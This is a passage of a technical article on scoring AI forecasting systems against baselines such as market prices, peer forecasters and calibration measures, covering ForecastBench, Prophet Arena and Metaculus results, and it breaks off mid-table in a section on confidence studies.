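| Forecast | Sees the price? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | No | 0.116 |
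| Language model without search | Yes | 0.103 |
| The price alone | – | 0.096 |
| AIA Forecaster with search | No | 0.085 |
| AIA Forecaster with search | Yes | 0.075 |

Without search, the language model's forecasts improved when it was given the market price but were still less accurate than the price itself. The system with search beat the price without being given it. That result, a score of 0.085, is therefore better evidence of independent skill than the headline 0.075, although 76 questions is a small sample.

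Because the events were already over, a search could return the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed it. Removing every forecast that an automated check had flagged changed the score on the wider benchmark by only 0.2%.

AIA Forecaster did less well on a harder set of 1,610 questions, which covered 322 actively traded markets in politics, economics and AI at five dates each. It scored 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. But the best weighted average of the two, with 67% on the price and 33% on AIA Forecaster, scored 0.106, so adding the system's forecasts improved on the price alone. The 95% interval for AIA Forecaster's weight runs from 12% to 47%, and may be too narrow if it treats the five forecasts about each market as independent.

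On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the same method gave the system 87% of the weight, and the average did slightly worse than the system alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing there. This isn't surprising, since the forecasts in that comparison came from the version that already had access to the price.

They also tested the system on live markets, where no search could reveal the outcome. On the 64 questions that closed in time, it scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For 1,750 questions that were still open, they used the market price as a stand-in for the answer. The mean squared distance from the price was 0.091 without search and 0.052 with it. This suggests that search helps, but distance from the price can't measure an advantage over the market, because copying the price would earn the best possible score,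 zero, and a forecaster who knew better than the traders would be penalized for disagreeing with them.

### Prophet Arena: accuracy without profit

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, compared language models with Kalshi prices on 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sport. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives every model the same news sources and the latest prices. It reports both a Brier score and the average return from betting one dollar on each market, where a return of 1 breaks even:

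| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.805 |

GPT-5's lead of 0.003 over the price is well within the margin of error, which is about 0.006 for each score. Since the models saw the price, they could score near 0.187 just by copying it. GPT-5 also lost nearly 6 cents per dollar.

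The losses are weaker evidence against the models than they look, because the betting rule always places a bet on whichever side looks better value, even if both are bad value. Suppose "yes" costs 72 cents and "no" costs 30. Those prices add up to more than a dollar, and rescaling them gives an implied probability of 70.6%. A forecaster who knows that the true probability is 71% is more accurate than the market, but still loses an average of 1.4 cents per dollar bet on "yes" and more on "no", so a sensible trader with that knowledge wouldn't bet.

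Returns also weight errors differently from the Brier score. If "yes" costs 5 cents, the true probability is 4% and a model's forecast is 6%, following the rule means buying "yes" and losing 20% of the stake on average. The same error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite another experiment, in which six language models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. This difference suggests that returns depend on much besides forecasting ability.

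Timing matters in Prophet Arena too. Some models were more accurate than the market well before an event, but the market was more accurate in the final hours, as traders reacted to breaking news. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the last three hours because the models couldn't search for themselves and those forecasts mostly tested access to the latest news. Including the late forecasts would have favoured the market.

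### The copier line

ForecastBench scores its market questions relative to the price on the day forecasts are due and puts the result on the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect. In August 2026, Dominus pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that this implies a score for submitting the price unchanged, which the leaderboard doesn't display. Dominus calls this score the copier line.

There are two versions, because the price in the prompt is ten days older than the one used for scoring:

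| Price submitted | Brier score | Brier Index | Leaderboard entries at or below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on the due date | 0.0769 | 72.26 | 239 of 273 |
| Price shown in the prompt | 0.0845 | 70.93 | 204 of 273 |

The lower line is the score for adding no information beyond what is in the prompt. On 11 August, the superforecasters' median forecast was 4.7 points above that line, and the best AI system, from the company Cassi, was 5.7 points above it. Both lines move as questions resolve. The upper line was at 76.31 in April, so an index score is hard to interpret without the line from the same date.

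Dominus also tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of the 527 would seem to beat the price by luck.

The post describes the 442 as losing to "the price they were shown", but the test compared them with the newer price from the due date. Someone who copied the older price from the prompt would trail the newer one by 0.0076 on average, and could be among the 442. So fewer than 442 probably lost to the price in the prompt.

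Without the correction, two entries beat the price, Cassi's system by 0.022 and the superforecasters' median by 0.017. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human comparison group from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out its system for topping the same leaderboard, and picking the best of hundreds of entries calls for a correction no matter who picks it.

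ForecastBench also runs its own set of models on identical questions with and without the market price. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, barely above the 50 earned by always answering 50%. With the price, it was 68.1, still below the 70.93 they would have earned by copying the price. Most of their apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the price in the prompt. The comparison doesn't cover systems from outside teams, such as Cassi's.

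### Incremental log-likelihood

None of these scores directly measures what a forecast adds to the price. Vaticinus Research does this by testing whether the forecast helps to predict outcomes once the price is known. Let $m$ be the price and $f$ the forecast, and fit the regression

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}=\beta_0+\beta_m\ln\frac{m}{1-m}+\beta_f\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

twice, with and without the last term. The incremental log-likelihood is the resulting gain in average log score:

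$$\Delta LL=\frac1N\Big[LL(y\mid m,f)-LL(y\mid m)\Big].$$

For a copier, the last term is redundant and the gain is zero. A gain of 0.09 nats means that the regression gives, as a geometric mean, about 9% more probability to what happened. Informative forecasts can score well even if they are badly calibrated, because the regression can rescale them. It can even give them a negative weight, so a forecaster who was reliably wrong would also score well.

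An extra term improves the fit to past data even if it is useless. For a useless forecast, $2N\Delta LL$ has an expected value of about 1, so the average spurious gain is $1/(2N)$. That is 0.002 nats with 250 questions and 0.018 with 28. Vaticinus Research subtracts this amount:

| Forecasters | Gain before correction (nats) | Gain after correction (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026 | 0.0046 | 0.0012 |
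| Superforecasters, July 2024 round | 0.109 | 0.091 |

The models range from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series, and the newer ones added no more than the older ones. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models added −0.003, so easier questions don't explain the superforecasters' advantage. The 95% interval for the gap is wide, though, at 0.004 to 0.177.

The human figure is much less certain than the models' because it comes from 23 people in one round, with about 28 questions each. Vaticinus Research confirmed the models' result on questions held out from the regression, but the superforecasters answered too few questions for that check.

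The date of the price may also matter. Vaticinus Research reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the price on the superforecasters' 56 questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 for the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round. The scores probably differ because Vaticinus Research used the older price from the prompts. If so, the superforecasters could have used ten days of news and price changes that the baseline lacked, whereas many of the models had only their prompts. Some of the 0.09 nats might then come from looking up the current price.

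Incremental log-likelihood works only for groups of models, because its rankings of individual models are unstable. When Vaticinus Research split the questions at random and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87 by Brier score but only 0.09 by incremental log-likelihood.

Systems from outside teams, many of which do their own research, averaged 0.004 nats, but almost zero without their best round. AIA Forecaster's 33% weight on actively traded markets is stronger evidence that research can add something to a price. Models probably have less to add in busy markets, since *When Do Language Models Add Value* reports that the corrections worth taking from a model shrink as more people trade.

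### Beating a well-calibrated market

Foresight Arena, the benchmark by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, scores AI agents by their edge over Polymarket (the price's Brier score minus the agent's), which it calls the Alpha Score. Murphy's decomposition splits it into two parts, because the uncertainty term is the same for both and cancels:

$$\alpha=(\text{resolution}_{\text{agent}}-\text{resolution}_{\text{market}})+(\text{reliability}_{\text{market}}-\text{reliability}_{\text{agent}}).$$

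If the market is perfectly calibrated, its reliability term is zero. To beat it, the agent needs higher resolution, meaning that it separates likely events from unlikely ones better, and the advantage must exceed the agent's own reliability term. Suppose the market's resolution is 0.058, the agent's is 0.065, and the agent's reliability term is 0.011. The agent's 0.007 advantage in resolution is smaller than its reliability term, so it scores 0.004 worse than the market.

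A lasting edge over a perfectly calibrated market shows that the agent has information the price lacks, because no one can improve on such a price using the price alone. But a forecaster can beat a badly calibrated market without any extra information. If events priced at 90% happen only 80% of the time, changing every 90% to 80% improves the Brier score by 0.01 per question on average. Incremental log-likelihood mostly avoids rewarding this correction, since the baseline regression, which uses only the price, can already rescale it.

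Small edges take a lot of data to detect. If the price is $b$, the agent says $p$ and the true probability is $q$, the variance of the edge on one question is $4q(1-q)(b-p)^2$. An agent that stays close to the price therefore has a steady score near zero, and a bolder agent has a noisier one. For an 80% chance of detecting an edge $\alpha$ at the 5% level, the number of independent questions must be at least

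$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\alpha}\right)^2\times4q(1-q)(b-p)^2.$$

When true probabilities are near 50% and forecasts are 15 percentage points from the market price, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400. The second figure may be too high. An agent that departs from the price only as far as its information justifies would have an edge of 0.01 when its forecasts are 10 points from the price. Because these smaller departures add less noise, about 620 questions would be enough.

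Detecting GPT-5's lead of 0.003 in Prophet Arena would take about 15,000 questions under the original assumptions. Prophet Arena has 72,136 markets, but they are far from independent because they belong to only 1,367 events.

Foresight Arena's leaderboard provides no evidence about real models yet. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated the results to illustrate the method, although the leaderboard lists names such as claude-opus-4-5 and gpt-5-2.

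A small edge in Brier score may still be large compared with what is achievable. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from sports, where adding the teams' win-loss records to a model that used only home advantage improved its score by 0.8 percentage points. The prediction market improved on that by another 0.4 points, half the gain from adding the records.

### Whether matching the market is an achievement

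A model can be a very good forecaster and still only match a liquid market or fall short of it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), from October, compares models with the market price about a minute before their information cutoff. Without search or other retrieval, every model scored 1.8 to 10.8 points below the market on the Brier Index. With full retrieval, six models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it.

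The paper adds that about 69% of Polymarket users lose money, which suggests that a forecaster as accurate as the market may already be better than most of them. This inference is weak because people can lose money without forecasting badly. In Prophet Arena, even bets based on the market's own probabilities lost 10%.

How impressive it is for a system to match the market depends mainly on whether it could see the price. A system that matches the market without seeing the price has worked out from public information roughly what the traders collectively knew, and it could probably do something similar for questions that have no market. Matching takes no skill if the system can simply copy the price. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can hide differences in ability that would matter where there are none. When a system can search, it is harder to tell whether it saw the price,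 since a news article may quote the odds.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions as well as the market did. In explaining its forecast for the April 2026 decision, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment, which sells human forecasting, takes this as a sign that the AI can't identify where the market is wrong. The system's statement is better evidence that it borrowed from the market than a similar score would be, but the evidence is limited to one system and a small number of decisions.

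Similarity to the price is weaker evidence. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and one anonymous entry among ForecastBench's top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. But about half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question about whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Two people who had never seen the price might both say 1%. Because outside teams don't publish their prompts, Dominus claims only that forecasts resemble prices.

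Running the same model with and without the price is more informative. Vaticinus Research compared 46 such pairs and found that providing the price moved forecasts towards it in all 17 families of models. This could still be sensible updating, because someone who thinks an event has a 40% chance and learns that a busy market puts it at 20% should usually lower their estimate. The superforecasters used the price too, and one wrote that 36% was "about right".

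An evaluator can test whether a system's forecasts contain information that the market price lacks. The evaluator hides the price from the system, records its forecasts, and checks whether combining them with the price from the same moment gives more accurate predictions on new questions than that price alone. A system that passes is worth consulting even if its forecasts alone are less accurate than the market's.

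## Other forecasters as the baseline

Market prices exist only for questions that people trade on. On other questions, an evaluator can compare forecasters with one another. This is easy when everyone answers the same questions, but people tend to pick the ones that interest them, and a language model released in 2026 can't forecast the events of 2024.

Raw scores depend heavily on which questions each forecaster answered. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that people can lower their Brier scores by choosing easier questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in seven language models' Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. In a comparison of forecasting agents, Murphy attributes 62% of the variance to question difficulty.

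Even forecasters who don't choose their questions can get an easy or a hard set by luck. Dominus's figures for ForecastBench imply that the market's squared error has a standard deviation of about 0.15 across questions. If two equally good forecasters each answer 57 random questions, the average difficulty of their sets will typically differ by about 0.028, which is more than the superforecasters' lead of 0.017 over the market.

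### The peer score

Metaculus compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. If $N$ people answered and $s_i$ is forecaster $i$'s log score, the peer score is

$$\text{Peer}_i=\frac{100}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(s_i-s_j)=100\,\frac{N}{N-1}\,(s_i-\bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average log score of all $N$. (The limits Metaculus publishes imply that it halves the result for numerical questions.) The scores on any question add up to zero, because each difference appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

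Suppose Ana gives an event 80%, Ben gives it 60%, and it happens. Their peer scores depend on who the third forecaster is:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Log score | Peer score with Cara | Peer score with Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | −0.22 | +63 | +8 |
| Ben | 60% | −0.51 | +20 | −35 |
| Cara | 30% | −1.20 | −84 | – |
| Dan | 90% | −0.11 | – | +26 |

Ben's same forecast scores above average when the third forecaster is Cara and well below average when it is Dan. Ana leads Ben by 43 points either way, because $\bar s$ cancels like any other shared baseline. Her lead also depends on the number of forecasters, through the factor $N/(N-1)$. It would be 58 points if only she and Ben had answered and 29 if a hundred people had, so questions with few forecasters count for more.

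If everyone answers every question, ranking by average peer score gives the same order as ranking by average log score. When people answer different questions, the peer score corrects for hard questions but not for strong opponents. For example, say Ana and Ben forecast two equally difficult questions, and both events happen. Ana said 80% against two people who said 90%, so she scores −12. Ben said 60% against two people who said 30%, so he scores +69. This is a serious problem for tracking AI over several years, because the peer score of a system that stays equally good will fall as its rivals improve.

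Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores, with zero for each question they skip. Someone who averages +5 on 100 questions therefore finishes ahead of someone who averages +40 on 10. The ranking rewards participation as well as accuracy, which suits a contest better than an estimate of ability.

Some researchers compare forecasters with the crowd's median forecast instead of its average score. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) takes the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people and subtracts the median's Brier score from the forecaster's. Using recent forecasts also adjusts for timing, because it compares someone who forecasts the day before an election with people who had nearly the same news. The median is usually harder to beat than the average forecaster. For example, Ben's forecast is the median in the first pool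 above, and its peer score is +20.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* takes each Brier score, subtracts the average for that question, and divides by the standard deviation. The division gives extra weight to questions on which everyone scored about the same. A lead of 0.01 counts as a full unit when the standard deviation is 0.01, but only a twentieth of a unit when the standard deviation is 0.2.

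### Pairwise relative skill

Evaluators of COVID-19 forecasts faced a similar problem, because teams joined late, missed weeks or covered only some places. One solution was to compare models two at a time, using only the forecasts that both had made. Let $\bar S_{i|ij}$ be model $i$'s average score on the questions it shares with model $j$, where lower is better. The ratio for the pair and model $i$'s relative skill are

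$$\theta_{ij}=\frac{\bar S_{i|ij}}{\bar S_{j|ij}},\qquad \theta_i=\Big(\prod_{j}\theta_{ij}\Big)^{1/M},$$

where the product runs over the $M$ models that share questions with $i$. A value below 1 means that the model did better than its typical rival.

Here are the Brier scores of three forecasters who answered partly different questions:

| Question | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | – | – |
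| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | – |
| 3 | – | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.02 |
| Raw average | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.05 |

Z has by far the best raw average, partly because of question 4, which only Z answered. The pairwise method ignores questions 1 and 4. X's error is 0.8 times Y's on question 2, and Z's is 0.8 times Y's on question 3, so X and Z tie.

Evaluators usually divide every $\theta_i$ by the value for a simple baseline model, so that the baseline scores 1. Dividing every value by the same number doesn't change the order. But if the baseline is also one of the models compared in the product, and some forecasts are missing, replacing it can change the order. Suppose P and Q score equally well on the questions they share, and a new model does badly on the questions it shares with P and well on those it shares with Q. Adding the new model to the product puts P ahead of Q, although their forecasts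 haven't changed. This could explain some of the changed rankings in *Mind the Baseline*.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

The two-way model, which Vaticinus Research used to compare superforecasters, can also connect forecasters who have no questions in common. For scores where lower is better, it treats $S_{fi}$ as forecaster $f$'s tendency to make errors, $\alpha_f$, plus the question's difficulty, $\gamma_i$, and noise. The evaluator fits the model to all the scores at once, subtracts each question's estimated difficulty from the scores on it, averages the results for each forecaster, and adds back the average difficulty $\bar\gamma$:

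$$A_f=\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_i\big(S_{fi}-\hat\gamma_i\big)+\bar\gamma.$$

With X, Y and Z, we can do the fit by hand. Set Y's $\alpha$ to zero, so that questions 2 and 3 have difficulties of 0.25 and 0.10. X did 0.05 better than Y on question 2, so X's $\alpha$ is −0.05, and question 1, where X scored 0.10, must have a difficulty of 0.15. Z did 0.02 better than Y on question 3, which makes question 4's difficulty 0.04. The average difficulty is 0.135, and the three methods give:

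| Forecaster | Raw average | Error relative to Y's | Difficulty-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.085 |
| Y | 0.175 | 1 | 0.135 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.115 |

Z ranks first by raw average, ties with X by ratios, and ranks behind X after the adjustment for difficulty. The last two results differ because the difficulty adjustment uses differences instead of ratios. An error one-fifth below the baseline is 0.05 lower when the baseline is 0.25, but only 0.02 lower when the baseline is 0.10.

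X and Z answered no questions in common, so the comparison between them depends entirely on Y. Longer chains are less reliable because each link adds error. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.02, the standard error of the whole comparison is 0.028 with two links and 0.045 with five.

The model also assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's expected error. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a more flexible approach from educational testing. It estimates people's expertise together with features of the events, including discrimination, which is how sharply an event separates good forecasters from bad ones.

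### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench began with ordinary Brier scores, which worked while people and models were answering the same questions. It now uses difficulty-adjusted scores. Bastani and colleagues explain that it estimates the difficulty of dataset questions, which it generates from sources such as economic statistics, with the two-way model. On market questions, the difficulty is the market's own squared error. (The benchmark's separate leaderboard for models without tools uses the two-way model for both kinds.)

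On market questions, the market is therefore the link between forecasters from different years, much as Y was the link between X and Z.

Estimating question difficulty in the dataset half requires models whose ability stays the same from round to round. An old model's knowledge goes out of date, and its decline could make newer questions look harder than they are. ForecastBench therefore drops models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. It also waits 50 days before ranking a new model, because rankings are unstable before then. Even after 50 days, only about 70% of the models in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

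The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, tested the method in a simulation where it knew the forecasters' true order. Dominus reports how closely the ranking from each method matched that order, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical:

| Method | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
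| Brier skill score (absolute form) | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

Some scenarios deliberately selected questions on which the market's errors poorly reflected how difficult forecasters found the questions. The low figure for raw scores is easy to believe, since raw scores don't correct for the choice of questions. The lead over the peer score depends more on the simulation, because a method does best when the simulated forecasters behave as it assumes. If real forecasters find different questions hard, or if the pool of rivals hardly changes, the lead could be smaller.

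Dominus checked one of these assumptions on real forecasts. Subtracting the market's squared error is fair if, when the market's error is 0.10 higher on a question, other forecasters' errors are also 0.10 higher. On average, their errors are only 0.067 higher, so the adjustment gives them too much credit on questions where the market did badly. This is partly luck, because when an unlikely event happens, the market's error rises sharply and forecasters who were less confident than the market have smaller errors.

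Dominus therefore also sorted the questions by market price, which doesn't involve the outcome. Forecasters again did best relative to the market on questions where it was least certain. The average entry's score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the questions with the most and least certain prices, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. For the 90 strongest entries, the difference was only 0.013. Reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool would change their score by just 0.0006, so the flaw had little effect on the comparison between superforecasters and AI.

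### Had AI caught up with the superforecasters?

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues projected that language models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026. It found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the best system, from Cassi (p = 0.41), or between the superforecasters and systems from xAI (p = 0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). Cassi's system was also the first named system to score better than the superforecasters on market questions.

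A high p-value is weak evidence of equality, because small samples can produce high p-values even when there is a real difference. Cassi beat the market price by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, but each margin has a 95% interval about 0.034 wide, so either could be clearly better than the other. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and together these count as much in the overall score as their 521 dataset questions, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question.

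The institute cautioned that the results could change as more questions resolved, and that they were more consistent with parity between AI and superforecasters than with an AI lead. It added that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that was becoming less reliable.

Good Judgment made this last caveat its main objection. It argued that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with forecasts from July 2024, made by people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had already criticized the conditions in April. The superforecasters had many questions and little time, and about eight of them answered each question, while a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16 and lets them update their forecasts. AI developers had since learned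 where the dataset questions come from.

The objection about working conditions is strong. The benchmark measured superforecasters working in a hurry, so matching their score is weak evidence of how a system would do against a well-run team. The age of the forecasts also matters, though less obviously. ForecastBench compares the superforecasters' forecasts with market prices from 2024, so they didn't have to predict 2026 with knowledge from 2024. But market prices may have become more accurate since then, perhaps because traders now use AI. That would make the same edge harder to achieve in 2026, and the comparison would underrate recent systems. The comparison would also underrate today's superforecasters if they have improved since 2024.

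Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time avoid this problem. In one, Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of its professional forecasters, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the following scores:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
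| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*AI forecasting in 2026* gives a 95% interval of 11.4 to 28.6 points for the professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025, which is too large to attribute to luck. Their lead in summer 2026 was tiny by comparison (p = 0.935). The 2026 results undercut Good Judgment's remark, in its July reply, that Metaculus's professionals had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin".

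The score depends heavily on which bots are in the team. The summer score is for the top ten bots, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The four best individual forecasters were all people, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous season.

In August 2026, a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, with 661 points to 621 for the best human. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, called language models close to the best human forecasters, after doubting a year earlier that they could compete. By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that the open problem was how well this carries over to less traditional ones, such as what would happen if a party won an election.

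The evidence for rough parity on ordinary questions is therefore much stronger than it was in July, and the newer evidence doesn't depend on the forecasts from 2024. It is still unclear how the best systems would do against Good Judgment's own teams. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026, which will help most if the participants can discuss the questions and update their forecasts.

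### A falling index with unchanged forecasts

Between 9 April and 10 August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6. They had made no new forecasts, and their edge over the market was the same. The drop came from the way ForecastBench converts an adjusted score to the Brier Index:

$$\text{index}=100\left(1-\sqrt{d+C}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, which is −0.0173 for the superforecasters. The anchor $C$ is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. Adding it turns a difference back into something that looks like an ordinary Brier score. As harder questions resolved, the anchor rose by 37%:

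| Date | Anchor | Superforecasters | Copying the due-date price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | 0.056 | 80.3 | 76.3 |
| 10 August | 0.077 | 75.6 | 72.3 |

The anchor is the same for everyone on a given day, so it doesn't affect that day's rankings, but it can make comparisons across dates badly misleading. Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August, which looks worse than the superforecasters' 80.3 in April. With April's anchor, Cassi's system would have scored about 81.5.

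The anchor also changes how large a lead looks. In April, Good Judgment converted the superforecasters' 80.3 and the best AI's 75.8 back into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. If both had kept the same edge over the market until August, their scores would have been 0.060 and 0.079. The difference would still have been 0.020, but the AI's error would have been only 33% larger.

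Dominus recommends quoting $d$ itself, which would solve the problem. Fixing the anchor at a published value would also work and keep the familiar 0 to 100 scale.

Converting to the index can also affect forecasts of progress. When Kučinskas and colleagues introduced it in March 2026, the projected date of parity moved from March to May 2027. The rankings were unchanged, but a straight line through Brier scores becomes a curve on the index, so extending a straight line gives a different date on each scale. (Whether the index is a proper score is a separate issue.)

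### Win rates against a reference model

Many tasks for language models, such as writing an essay, have no outcome against which to score a probability. Evaluators can instead give two models the same prompt and ask a person or another model which answer is better. To save money, they may compare every model with a single reference model and rank the models by the share of prompts each one wins.

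This works only if preferences are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Averages of scores are always transitive, but win rates needn't be. Probability forecasts give a simple example. Suppose three events all happen, and three models had given them these probabilities:

| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 90% |
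| 3 | 50% | 90% | 70% |

All three models have a Brier score of 0.117. Yet A beats B on two events out of three, B beats C on two out of three, and C beats A on two out of three. If we count the reference as winning half of its contests with itself, the ranking depends entirely on the choice of reference:

| Reference model | First (67%) | Second (50%) | Third (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A | B |
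| B | A | B | C |
| C | B | C | A |

The same cycle can arise with written answers if coding, mathematics and creative-writing prompts replace the three events and answer quality replaces the probabilities. This can happen even if the judge is consistent on every prompt. A judge can also be inconsistent on a single prompt, for instance by caring about length when comparing A with B and about factual errors when comparing B with C.

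Comparing every pair of models removes the dependence on one reference. Evaluators often summarise the results with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating $a$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{a_i}}{e^{a_i}+e^{a_j}}.$$

In the example, all three models get the same rating, which agrees with their Brier scores. Setting one model's rating to zero only shifts the scale, because the formula depends on differences between ratings.

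The ratings still depend on which models take part, much as Ben's peer score depended on Cara and Dan. Suppose a company enters a second copy of B, and the two copies each win half of their contests with each other. Because A usually beats B and C usually loses to B, the extra copy raises A's average win rate to 56% and lowers C's to 44%, while each B averages 50%. A moves into first place even though its answers have not changed.

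Comparing every pair also takes much more work. With twenty models, it requires 190 comparisons, whereas comparing 19 of them with a single reference requires 19. A less laborious check is to repeat some of the comparisons with a second reference model whose strengths differ from the first one's. If two models swap places by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should compare them directly before ranking one above the other.

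## Relative calibration

Calibration compares forecasts only with outcomes, but a calibration figure still means little without a baseline. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about individual cases.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ forecasts into bins, often ten bins that are each 10 percentage points wide. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ forecasts with an average of $\bar p_b$, and a share $\bar y_b$ of those events happened, then

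$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\big|.$$

Suppose 60 forecasts average 75%, and 65% of those events happen. Another 40 forecasts average 25%, and 30% of those events happen. The ECE is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$. The reliability term in Murphy's decomposition squares the same gaps.

In the rainy town, the forecaster who always says 30% and the better-informed one who says 0% or 60% both have an ECE of zero. ECE can't distinguish between them because it doesn't measure resolution.

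Expected calibration error (ECE) can also rank the worse forecaster first. Yang and colleagues give the example of two events with true probabilities of 90% and 10%. A forecaster who predicts 100% and 0% has an ECE of 0.10 and an expected Brier score of 0.10, while one who predicts 50% for both has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25.

### A model's confidence in its own answers

When a language model answers a quiz question and says it is 80% sure, it is forecasting the event "my answer is correct". Two models that answer the same questions are therefore forecasting different events, and the base rate for each is that model's accuracy. A model with accuracy $a$ that always stated $a$ as its confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of $a(1-a)$.

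Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer. Model B is right 60% of the time. It assigns 90% confidence to its answers on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and its accuracy on each half matches its confidence.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast at the model's own accuracy | 0.09 | 0.24 |
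| Skill against a constant 50% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Skill against the model's own accuracy | 0 | 0.375 |

The order changes because the last row uses a different baseline for each model. Scoring against a constant 50% measures the answers and the confidence together, and A wins because it makes fewer mistakes. Scoring against each model's own accuracy measures whether its confidence helps a user tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which B's does and A's does not.

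Even so, A can be as useful as B, or more useful. Suppose a user has 100 answers from each model and can check and correct 50 per model. Checking 50 of A's answers at random leaves 5 errors, as does checking the 50 answers on which B's confidence was 30%. If the user can check only 25 per model, about 7.5 errors remain in A's answers and 22.5 in B's.

Another common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for A and 0.81 for B. Like skill against own accuracy, it does not reward accuracy alone, but it does not measure miscalibration because it depends only on the order of the confidence levels.

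### Recent confidence studies

Developers rarely publish calibration figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found none in the reports for nine recent models or model families.

In July, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Their baseline is a guesser who picks one of four options at random and says 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The skill scores here follow from their published figures:

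| | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill against the guesser | Skill against own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
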